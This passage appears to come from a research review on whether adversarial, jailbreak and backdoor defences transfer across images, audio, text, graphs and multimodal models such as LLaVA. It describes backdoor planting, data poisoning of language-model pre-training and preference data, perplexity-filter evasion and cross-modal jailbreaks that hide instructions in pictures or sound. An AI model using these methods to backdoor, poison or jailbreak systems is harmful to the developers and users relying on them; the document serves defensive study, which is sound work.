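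The adaptive test used only 120 fake and 120 real recordings, so small differences in the table mean little. It also used an approximate gradient instead of the exact one through the diffusion process, and ran for only 20 steps. Kayhan and Yan warn that a longer attack may do more damage. The defence is also slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds on average for an ordinary recording.

### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing for text

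Some jailbreaks contain strings of characters that no person would write, and a perplexity filter looks for such text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50.

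A filter that measures perplexity over a whole prompt can miss a short strange passage in a long one. If 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 20 strange ones have a perplexity of 5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 60. A windowed filter avoids this by checking the prompt in short sections.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of a perplexity filter, which detects odd text. Both caught every prompt produced by an automatic attack that optimises a string of tokens, but let through every plainly worded request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Because the filter doesn't detect harmful intent, it offers no protection against a jailbreak in fluent English.

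*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, says that these filters rarely reject legitimate prompts, but Jain and colleagues found that about one in ten ordinary prompts was flagged on average. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, even a filter that catches every attack would raise roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one.

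Attackers who knew about the filter nearly always got past the simple version, but only about 20% of their prompts passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues found that the attack had trouble producing text that was both effective and natural. This is a reason to expect text to differ from images, where an attacker can usually add a detector's score to the objective and follow the gradient. Searching for words that work is already difficult, and each extra requirement makes it harder.

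However, this advantage comes from the weakness of current search methods and may not last. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that strictly filtering a language-model agent's stored memories by perplexity suppressed some older attacks but was less effective against a newer one, unless the agent also became noticeably less useful.

Paraphrasing is the nearest text equivalent of purification. A second language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the protected model, keeping the meaning but breaking up any exact string an attack depends on. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* reports that gradient-based attacks in late 2023 had difficulty bypassing either paraphrasing or perplexity filters. It still calls for attacks designed to test these defences, and for measurements of how much the defences reduce performance.

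Like purification, paraphrasing can remove information the task needs. It may work for a general question but not for a request to find the mistake in a line of code. A faithful paraphrase also preserves the meaning of a harmful request, so paraphrasing works better against attacks that depend on exact wording than against those that depend on meaning.

### Removing suspicious links from graphs

Cleaning a graph usually means editing its links. One method removes links between nodes that have little in common. In a citation network where each paper has a list of words, a common measure of similarity is the Jaccard index:

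J = number of shared words / number of different words in the two lists together

If two papers have 20 words each and share 8, their similarity is 8/32, or 0.25. If they share none, their similarity is 0 and the defender deletes the link between them. The defender assumes that papers usually cite similar papers, while an attacker gains most by connecting a target to nodes unlike it. The method suits networks where similar nodes tend to be linked. It would wrongly delete links in a network that connects buyers with sellers, where most genuine links join different kinds of node.

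Low-rank repair works on the whole table of links instead. It breaks the table down into a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the strongest few. For example, a network might have two groups of ten nodes, with every node linked to itself and the rest of its group, plus one false link between the groups. Keeping the two strongest patterns leaves the genuine links at about 1.0 and reduces the false one to about 0.2. Real networks are less tidy, so the repair also weakens genuine links that don't fit a broad pattern.

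ME-Net, an image defence, uses a related idea. It deletes many pixels at random, then fills them in by assuming that the picture has a simple overall structure. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it, along with twelve other defences, although its designers had tested it thoroughly against adaptive attacks.

The graph versions have done little better. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) designed adaptive attacks for seven popular graph defences, including both kinds of cleaning. Most of the defences were no more robust than an ordinary graph network, or only slightly more. They had looked much stronger in earlier tests because the attacks in those tests didn't take the defence into account.

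These defences rely on real properties of graphs, just as the consistency check relies on a real property of speech. An attacker who knows which property a defence relies on can choose changes that preserve it, so relying on a real property doesn't make a defence strong. Borrowed methods can also outperform purpose-built ones. In Kayhan and Yan's adaptive test on AASIST, rounding, a technique from image defences, beat a defence built for audio. How well a defence withstands adaptive attacks is a better guide to its strength than whether it was designed for a particular data type.

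## Do poisoning and backdoor defences work across data types?

A defender can look for a backdoor in a model's inputs, in the model itself, or in its training data. Researchers have tested the same backdoor defences on images, text and audio, sometimes in a single experiment, so we have more direct evidence about whether these methods transfer than we do for adversarial examples. None of the main comparisons includes graphs.

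### Perturbing inputs to expose a trigger

STRIP-ViTA makes many altered copies of an input and raises an alarm if the model's answers hardly change. Gao and colleagues tested it on 28 backdoored models, using 100 copies of each input. For pictures, they overlaid a second picture, which could come from an unrelated dataset. For spoken commands, they mixed in another recording. For text, they replaced 70% of the words with important words from other texts.

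They set the alarm threshold using only clean inputs. For a 3% false alarm rate, the threshold is the entropy below which 3% of clean inputs fall. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that the detector then missed.

| Data and model | Missed at 3% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures and traffic signs, four convolutional networks | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 2.05% | 7.1% |
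| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.1% |
| Spoken commands as raw sound, convolutional network | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken commands as a frequency chart, convolutional network | 5.45% | 7.75% |

Gao and colleagues summarise these results as no errors on images, 1.1% of triggers missed in text and 3.55% in audio. The text figure matches the average of 2.05% and 0.15%, which leaves out the 3.5% for the other complaints model. Including it raises the average to 1.9%. The audio figure is for the better of the two models and excludes triggered recordings that failed to fool the model.

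One exception was also an image model, a backdoored classifier that other researchers had published. The detector missed 7.3% of its triggered pictures at a 3% false alarm rate, more than for any text or audio model in the table. Its backdoor worked 97.4% of the time, whereas those in the other four image models always worked. Gao and colleagues expect weaker backdoors to be harder to detect.

Some of the extra design work for text had little to do with the data being text. On film reviews, the detector missed 10.3% of triggers at first, and 2.05% once the replacement words came only from reviews with the opposite opinion. This change helps because the task has just two classes, so a two-class image task might need it too.

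The triggers in the text tests were also fairly long. The one for film reviews had seven words in fixed positions. If the detector replaces 70% of the words at random, a one-word trigger remains in only 30% of the copies, but at least one word of a seven-word trigger remains in about 92%. When Gao and colleagues varied the trigger length on the complaints data, longer triggers were easier to detect, but the one-word trigger worked only 70% of the time.

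In *SpeechGuard*, Xin and Lv (2024) adapted the method further for speech. Adding a second recording at its original volume can drown out a quiet command or barely affect a loud one, so they scaled the second recording to be 10 decibels quieter than the command. At a 5% false alarm rate, their detector missed at most 0.75% of triggered recordings on a convolutional network, but between 2.55% and 10% on a recurrent one. They tested both networks on the same datasets and trigger types, so the architecture made a clear difference. They did not compare their detector with the unmodified one, so it is hard to say how much the scaling helped.

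They also tried to clean the recordings they caught, using a network that masks the trigger's frequencies. This reduced the attack success rate from over 97% to below 10%. The model then recognised 61–95% of the cleaned commands correctly, and did worst when the trigger was random noise, which overlaps with speech. They trained the network by comparing triggered recordings with clean ones, but a defender facing an unknown trigger may have no suitable pairs.

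### Seven defences on images, audio and text

BackdoorMBTI, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, appeared at the KDD conference in 2025 and allows a broader comparison. In the main experiments, they poisoned 10% of the training data for a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, a small convolutional network that recognises spoken commands, and a BERT model that judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then applied seven defences:

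- **Activation clustering** groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the network and flags the suspicious groups.
- **STRIP** is the method behind STRIP-ViTA.
- **Anti-backdoor learning** picks out training examples that seem to be poisoned, then trains the network to unlearn them.
- **Fine-tuning** continues training on clean examples.
- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean examples, then fine-tunes the rest.
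- **Channel Lipschitz pruning** removes the channels that amplify small changes most, and needs no data.
- **Neural Cleanse** searches for a small change that pushes any input into one class, and treats that change as a likely trigger.

The table covers two attacks for each data type and three of the defences. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with accuracy on ordinary inputs in brackets.

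| Attack | No defence | Anti-backdoor learning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, images | 95% (77%) | 0% (54%) | 3% (78%) | 2% (70%) |
| WaNet, images | 99% (78%) | 2% (27%) | 9% (78%) | 2% (71%) |
| Blend, audio | 96% (90%) | 94% (81%) | 0.3% (91%) | 1% (72%) |
| DABA, audio | 92% (89%) | 26% (4%) | 31% (91%) | 1% (51%) |
| BadNets, text | 100% (86%) | 100% (49%) | 18% (80%) | 0% (51%) |
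| AddSent, text | 100% (88%) | 33% (46%) | 26% (80%) | 100% (51%) |

Judged by attack success alone, anti-backdoor learning worked only on images, and even there it was barely usable because it lowered the model's accuracy by 23 points under BadNets and 51 under WaNet. The text model ended up with 49% accuracy, no better than chance, so its 100% attack success rate may mean only that it gave nearly every sentence the attacker's label. The clearest evidence that the defence doesn't transfer is the Blend attack on audio, where the model stayed fairly accurate and the backdoor still worked.

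Fine-pruning also ruined the text model. After each of the four text attacks, accuracy was 50.92% and the attack success rate was either 0% or 100%. A model that gives every sentence the same label would produce these numbers, so the 0% for BadNets isn't evidence that the defence worked. Yu and colleagues blame the lack of batch normalisation in BERT, but this can't be the whole explanation, because if the method had found nothing to prune, it should have left the model roughly as it was.

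Channel Lipschitz pruning changed accuracy and attack success on audio by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point, which suggests that it removed practically nothing. There are no results for it on text.

### Why fine-tuning looks worse on text

Fine-tuning was the best defence overall. On images, it reduced attack success rates from 83–100% to 3–9%. On audio, it reduced the rates for three of the four attacks to below 2%. It looks much weaker on text, where the rates were still between 18% and 50%.

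Most of that difference probably comes from the number of classes. An image model with 78% accuracy mislabels 22% of pictures, spread over nine wrong classes, so any one class receives about 2.4% of the pictures that don't belong to it, even without a backdoor. With only two classes, every mistake produces the other label, so a clean text model with 80% accuracy would show an "attack success rate" of about 20%. Three of the four text attacks ended up between 18% and 26%.

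The fourth, an attack called LWP, still had a 50% success rate after fine-tuning. Before any defence, its success rate was 100%, yet the model also classified 52% of the triggered sentences correctly. Both figures can be true only if about half of those sentences already had the label the attacker wanted, in which case the attack would appear to succeed around 50% of the time even on a clean model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed most of the effect of all four text backdoors, so it transferred better than the raw figures suggest.

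It did lower the text model's accuracy by 6 to 8 points, while the image and audio models improved slightly. The image model may have improved because it was weak to begin with. Its 77% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, where Gao and colleagues' small ResNets reached 91%, and an undertrained model can benefit from any further training. A better image model might have lost accuracy too.

A model can also get triggered inputs wrong even when attack success is low. After fine-tuning, an attacker could no longer reliably choose the audio model's answer, but could still cause errors. The model recognised 85% of commands with the Blend trigger, but only 8% with the DABA trigger and 17% with another called GIS.

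### Detection scores close to chance

Yu and colleagues describe the results of activation clustering as promising, although they add that its effectiveness is low. Its F1 score was about 15% for every data type. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall R, the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Activation clustering did no better on images than a detector that flags half of the data at random, so its poor results on text and audio aren't evidence that it failed to transfer. When 10% of the data is poisoned, such a random detector has 10% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of about 17%.

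STRIP gave less consistent results than it had in Gao and colleagues' own tests. On text, it caught 71–99% of triggered sentences, but about four in five of its alarms were false. On images, it caught 99% of WaNet triggers but only 10% of those from SSBA, an attack that gives each image its own trigger. Abbasi and colleagues warn that many standard image defences struggle with triggers like these because these defences assume the attacker reuses one pattern.

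On audio, STRIP's F1 scores were about 16%, again close to chance. But when Yu and colleagues gave 25% of the training data wrong labels, STRIP's score against a high-frequency trigger rose from 17% to 76%. The data type and trigger were the same in both tests, so a poor score in one setting is weak evidence about how STRIP performs on audio in general. STRIP's threshold may have been badly placed for some models.

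Yu and colleagues also conclude that noisy data and labels help defenders. They base this partly on average detection accuracy, which rose from 62.8% to 68.2% with wrong labels. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, with 10% of the examples poisoned, a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%.

### Repairing speech models

Fine-pruning did worse in another test on spoken commands. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) applied it to five kinds of network in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*. On a ResNet, average accuracy fell from 95% to 32%, and the attacks still succeeded 25% of the time. A ResNet normally has batch normalisation, so a lack of it can't explain this result.

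They proposed a form of fine-tuning with the loss:

L(θ) = L₀(θ) + λ‖∇L₀(θ)‖

L₀ is the ordinary loss on clean recordings, ∇L₀ its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and λ the weight of the penalty. In the backdoored speech models tested, the neurons serving the backdoor usually had larger gradients than those serving only the normal task. The penalty therefore changes the backdoor neurons most. On the ResNet, it reduced average attack success from 92% to 10% and left accuracy at 90%. It did less well on a small convolutional network, where attacks still succeeded 32% of the time.

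Zhou and colleagues present this as the first specialised backdoor defence for audio. However, the formula contains nothing specific to sound and could be applied unchanged to an image model. Their main tables compare the defence only with fine-pruning. A comparison with plain fine-tuning would be more useful, since fine-tuning worked well on spoken commands in BackdoorMBTI.

Fine-tuning is a less dependable defence when the backdoor is in a large pre-trained model. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) attacked HuBERT and WavLM, two public speech models that developers adapt to many tasks. The attacker downloads such a model and trains it further so that ordinary recordings keep useful internal representations, but any recording with a siren or a barking dog in the background gets nearly the same fixed, uninformative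 one. The attacker then publishes the altered model and doesn't need to know what others will build with it.

The trigger caused significant harm in nine tasks, and the backdoor withstood established defences. Extensively fine-tuning the whole model could weaken the backdoor, but this takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each task. Developers often train only a small new component on top of the public model, which leaves the attacker's changes in place. How much of a model the defender retrains may therefore matter more than whether it processes sound or text.

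Attacks don't always transfer between data types either, although those in BackdoorMBTI generally did. Yun and colleagues also adapted to speech an earlier attack on pre-trained models from another data type, but it was ineffective under their conditions.

### Audio triggers that change the whole recording

STRIP relies on a dominant trigger, which suits attacks that play a tone over speech, but an attacker can also use a change of emotional tone or the echo of a particular room as the trigger. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on seven audio attacks against a model that identifies speakers. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered recording gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

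| Detector | Sine tone | Emotional voice | Room echo | Average over seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 100.0% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 90.4% |
| SCALE-UP | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| NEO | 48.9% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| TeCo | 8.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 22.8% |
| STEP | 100.0% | 97.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

SCALE-UP, a defence from image research, multiplies all the numbers in an input and flags the input if the label stays the same. On this speech model it was no better than guessing, because the system adjusts every recording to a standard level before classifying it. A recording with a peak of 0.2 and a copy scaled to a peak of 0.3 become identical after the adjustment, so the model gives them the same label whether or not there is a trigger.

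Wang and colleagues also ran SCALE-UP on a speaker verification system without this adjustment, and its AUROC was above 98%. The model, dataset and attack also differed, and the team tested only one attack, which adds a fixed tone. Still, the adjustment removes any signal SCALE-UP could use, so the processing pipeline explains its failure much better than a general difference between sound and images does.

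NEO covers short sections of a recording and checks whether the model's answer changes. According to Wang and colleagues, it failed because many triggers affect the whole recording, so covering one section doesn't remove them. TeCo, which measures how the label responds to distortions, did worse than guessing on average. Reversing its scores would raise the average to 77.2%, but on an ultrasonic trigger it scored 85.4% without reversal, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to reverse the scores.

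STEP combines two tests and needs only the model's final labels. One mixes the recording with other speech, as STRIP does, and records how often the label changes. The other applies 11 milder distortions, such as noise, echo or a change of speed, which shouldn't affect an ordinary recording much but may disable a delicate trigger. Each test learns what is normal from clean recordings, and STEP combines their scores:

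s = (1 − β)s₁ + βs₂, where β = (1/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here s₁ is the score from the distortions, s₂ is the score from mixing, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances on clean recordings. If v₁ is 0.04 and v₂ is 0.01, β is 0.8, so the mixing score gets more weight because it varies less.

Both tests are needed. Mixing alone scored 99.8% on the sine tone but only 57% on the emotional voice and 58% on the room echo. The distortions alone scored about 94% on the voice and echo and 89.5% on the tone. This suggests that how well each test works depends heavily on the kind of trigger. A detector built to find patches in images could have similar trouble with an attack that changes the whole picture.

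Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data in their tests of STEP. They didn't test an attacker who knows about STEP, but they argue that a trigger strong enough to survive the distortions would probably stand out when mixed with other speech. Adaptive attacks have defeated other input detectors that were defended with similar arguments, so this argument needs testing. STEP also runs the model 26 more times for each recording. Its average AUROC fell to about 92% when both the task and the architecture changed.

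### Inspecting the model itself

An organisation that downloads a model may want to check it for backdoors (also called trojans) before using it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a classifier, MNTD, to do this. For each task, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models on a small dataset. They gave every model the same ten inputs and trained MNTD to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs. While training MNTD, they also optimised the inputs to make the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible.

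The backdoored models had to be varied, because the defender doesn't know what trigger to expect. Xu and colleagues generated random triggers with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

The mask m marks where the trigger t goes, and α sets the trigger's transparency. For a picture, m might cover a small square, and for a recording, a tenth of a second. Words can't be partly transparent, so text needed a separate version, in which the trigger is one or two added words and the detector works on word vectors.

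The table gives the AUROC for models with a local trigger, such as a patch or an added word.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 pictures | Spoken commands | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 73% | 86% | 80% | 88% |
| Neural Cleanse | 92% | 54% | 91% | Not applicable |
| Spectral signatures | 56% | 88% | 50% or less | 96% |
| STRIP | 85% | 86% | 90% | Not applicable |
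| MNTD | 99.8% | 92% | 99.9% | 89% |

MNTD averaged 97% across all the tests, which also included blended triggers and records of electricity use. It was the best detector on everything except film reviews, where spectral signatures, a method that looks for outliers in the training data, did better. The comparison is somewhat unfair because STRIP and spectral signatures were not designed to judge whole models, so Xu and colleagues had to adapt them.

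Neural Cleanse did almost equally well on images of digits and on spoken commands but was close to guessing on CIFAR-10, so its performance differed far more between the two image datasets than between digits and speech. Yu and colleagues used it only on images because it requires fixed-size inputs, but these results show that it can work on short recordings.

Xu and colleagues also tested MNTD against attackers who knew everything about it and trained their backdoored models to evade it. To counter these attackers, the researchers chose part of the detector at random each time they used it and adjusted the rest to fit. This version still reached an AUROC of about 90%. MNTD is one of the few backdoor defences here that have been properly tested against attackers who adapt to them.

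The detection procedure transfers well, but the trained detector doesn't, because each new task requires training thousands of new models. This is feasible for small networks like the CIFAR-10 models Xu and colleagues used. Those they trained to build the detector were only 39% accurate, and those they inspected were 61% accurate. Training thousands of large language models to check one would cost far too much.

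### What a four-year competition found

The largest test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen. The tasks began with image classification and, over about four years, expanded to include sentiment analysis, question answering, object detection, malware analysis and large language models. TrojAI's results are stronger evidence than most published comparisons because the teams didn't choose the test models.

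Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in their final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that a detector that works on one kind of data often fails on another. The teams could keep the general technique roughly the same, but adapting it took a lot of work, which suggests that much of a defence's design doesn't transfer between data types.

The teams mostly used two techniques. One looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean models to compare against, but the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect in large, complex networks. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

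Trigger inversion is harder for language models because they have so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, and a trigger can also be a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

They also found "natural" backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Trigger inversion may therefore flag a model that nobody has tampered with. The defender would still learn about a real weakness, but not whether the supplier is trustworthy.

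Reese and colleagues report that no known method completely removes a backdoor without harming the model. The methods they tested reduced the threat, but a defender couldn't be sure the backdoor was completely gone.

### Poisoning without a trigger

STRIP, STEP and Neural Cleanse all rely on detecting the effects of a trigger, but some poisoning doesn't use one. In image classification, an attacker can slightly alter correctly labelled training pictures so that the network represents them much like one particular picture from another class. The trained model then misclassifies that picture, which the attacker doesn't need to alter. Reese and colleagues cite an early attack of this kind, *Poison Frogs!*, in which no single training picture looked suspicious. Because the training labels are correct, checking them doesn't help, and a certificate against changed labels wouldn't cover this attack.

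An attacker may poison a graph by adding a few links rather than a set of examples. These links affect what the model learns about many nodes, so removing one suspicious node may not undo the damage. Defenders can delete links between dissimilar nodes, but adaptive attacks have largely defeated this defence. Filters for poisoned pictures usually look for a group of unusual examples, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent group would be in a single connected graph.

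An attacker can poison a language model by publishing text and waiting for developers to collect it. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four aims. Three of the effects persisted after later safety training. One of these, a change in the model's stated beliefs, needs no trigger phrase. An attack that made the model's output useless persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

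Attackers can also target a later stage of training, in which people or other models choose the better of two answers. With direct preference optimisation, a common method, poisoning 0.5% of these choices was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple filters for unusual data didn't prevent it. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning, attackers had to poison about 5% to plant a trigger that unlocked harmful answers. The training method can therefore change the amount of poison needed about tenfold for the same type of data.

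The percentage of poisoned data may be the wrong measure for pre-training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their attack used a trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for poisoning without a trigger.

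If the number does stay constant, the attack gets no harder as training sets grow, but the poison becomes much rarer. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.000025%. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would raise about a million false alarms. BackdoorMBTI poisons 10% of its training data, so its results are weak evidence of how a defence would perform under those conditions.

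## Models that take images, text and audio together

Many current models accept images, speech and text in the same prompt, so whether attacks and defences transfer between types of input matters within a single system. All the inputs feed the same language model, and a defence designed for one type has to work alongside others it wasn't designed for.

### How pictures and sounds reach the language model

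LLaVA, a public model that appears in many security tests, has three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, a small projection network converts them into the kind of vector the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. The version that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels divides each one into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24, or 576, vectors. The picture works like 576 extra tokens, except that its vectors needn't match any word in the vocabulary. Models that accept speech usually have an audio encoder that does the same for sound.

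LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. This encoder stayed fixed while the rest of LLaVA was trained to work with its output.

This design lets an attacker use gradients to alter a picture and so steer the vectors that enter the language model, whereas a text prompt has to consist of real tokens.

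Kapoor and colleagues describe several cross-input attacks that exploit such connections. In one, the attacker hides an instruction in a picture or sound, and harmless text beside it leads the model to follow the instruction. In another, the attacker alters a picture or recording so that its vector resembles that of unrelated content, which misleads any system that relies on the shared vectors. Attackers have also poisoned the audio or video in training data to control a model's text output. Defences are scarcer, and Wen and colleagues note a lack of defences designed specifically for jailbreaks through audio and video.

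### A robust image encoder without retraining the rest

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, adapted adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder so that it could replace the original in existing models. Their method, FARE, minimises this loss over many pictures:

L = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², with no pixel of z more than ε from x

φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. Training searches for the altered picture z whose vector under φ is furthest from the original encoder's vector for the unaltered picture x, then updates φ to bring the two vectors closer. The method needs no labels. It keeps the new encoder's output on ordinary pictures close to the original's, so the projection and the language model can stay as they are. The training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

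An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder adversarially to classify ImageNet pictures. CLIP classifies by the angle between vectors, so training could change their lengths without affecting the loss, but LLaVA uses the lengths too. TeCoA also fitted the encoder to ImageNet's classes. On ordinary pictures, LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures how well its captions agree with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 to 88.3 with TeCoA and to 102.4 with FARE. A defence that suits an image classifier can therefore damage a larger system that uses the same encoder.

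When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, LLaVA's caption score was 3.1 with the original encoder and 40.9 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, such as advice to sell stocks because markets were crashing, on 25 pictures each. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none with FARE. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps succeeded much less often, so a shorter test would have made LLaVA with the original encoder look safer than it was.

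In a jailbreak test with an unaltered picture, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 harmful requests using the original image encoder and to 13 using FARE, a robust encoder. When the attacker could change pixels by up to 16 steps, the figures were 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. FARE prevented most of the extra harmful answers caused by the altered picture, but it couldn't stop the language model from answering requests it would have answered anyway. At 64 steps, the figures rose to 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that better attacks might do more damage.

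CLIP also has a text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use but other systems do. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) constructs a loss for this encoder similar to FARE's. The general method carried over from images, but training has to search over changes to text instead of small changes to pixels.

### Stronger attacks and better encoders

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained FARE for larger pictures and tested it with an attack budget of 8 brightness steps, twice that used in its training. They compared it with encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start, and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with those encoders. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions about pictures. The stronger attack tries several correct answers as starting points, then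 attacks the pictures that withstood it again with more precise calculations.

| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, simple attack | Captions, stronger attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
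| Adversarial training on web pictures and captions | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA's other parts | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE's caption score is two-thirds lower under the stronger attack than under the simple one. Schlarmann and colleagues had already used a similar series of attacks at 4 steps, so their original test wasn't especially weak. The larger budget of 8 steps probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Attacks aimed at a chosen caption also mostly succeeded against FARE at 8 steps, after always failing at 4.

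Malik and colleagues attribute the better encoder's robustness to adversarial training on images and text together, and argue that scale alone isn't enough. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of joint training from that of scale, because the encoder trained only on ImageNet was smaller and had far less data, and they didn't test one trained on a web-scale collection of images without text. They also show that two larger encoders with extra adversarial training on ImageNet classification did worse than the one in the table, so more training on a pure image task can hurt.

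They also applied adversarial training to LLaVA with its original encoder, using altered pictures and the loss for the whole written answer. The caption score on ordinary pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and both scores under the stronger attack were zero. They kept the encoder fixed, so training could change only the parts that process its output vectors. If a faint alteration can move those vectors almost anywhere, these parts have little reliable information to use. The same training helped when the encoder was already robust, but also updating that encoder reduced the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

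Adding random noise to the picture protected the original model surprisingly well, even against an attacker who averaged gradients over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues say the protection doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge who adapt to the defence, so they recommend it only against attackers without that knowledge. They also tested a text defence, which warned the model in the prompt that the picture might have been altered. Under the stronger attack, this warning and other changes to the prompt helped the original model only marginally.

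### Does safety training on text cover pictures and speech?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If the language model represented a request the same way whether it arrived as text, speech or a picture of the words, training on text should cover all three.

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Omni-SafetyBench* with 972 harmful requests, each converted into 24 forms. They first checked whether a model could describe the input, then counted harmful answers only among inputs it had understood, because a model that misunderstands a request may look safe by accident. The table shows the rates for MiniCPM-o-2.6, a public model, before and after training on four safety datasets.

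| Safety data added | Text | Picture of words, with text | Speech, with text | Picture, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| HH-Harmless, text only | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, text only | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard, pictures and text | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL, pictures and text | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

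Safety training on text carried over only partly to speech and pictures. Training on HH-Harmless, a text dataset, cut harmful answers by 63% for text, 46% for speech and 35% for pictures. The datasets with pictures worked better on speech than either text dataset, although they contained no speech. This suggests training on a second channel helps a model recognise harmful requests more generally, but the datasets differ in their examples, so the extra channel may not be the only cause.

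Pan and colleagues then converted two of the datasets into each form of input and trained separate copies of the model on the converted data. Training on the matching form helped slightly more than training on the original data. Results on the combined form still improved least, so converting existing data doesn't seem to be enough.

The requests in these inputs were spoken, drawn or split between channels, with no optimised noise added, so a robust encoder would have no alteration to resist.

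Newer models had similar weaknesses, to different degrees. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of the requests it understood when they used one kind of input, 19.8% when they used two and 27.5% when they combined sound, text and pictures or video. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 7.3%, 9.3% and 11.3%, so combining inputs does not always cause a large increase.

*The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues that the more similar a model's internal representations of text and speech are, the more readily a text jailbreak works when spoken. The same similarity should also help safety training carry over between the two.

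### Do attacks transfer between vision-language models?

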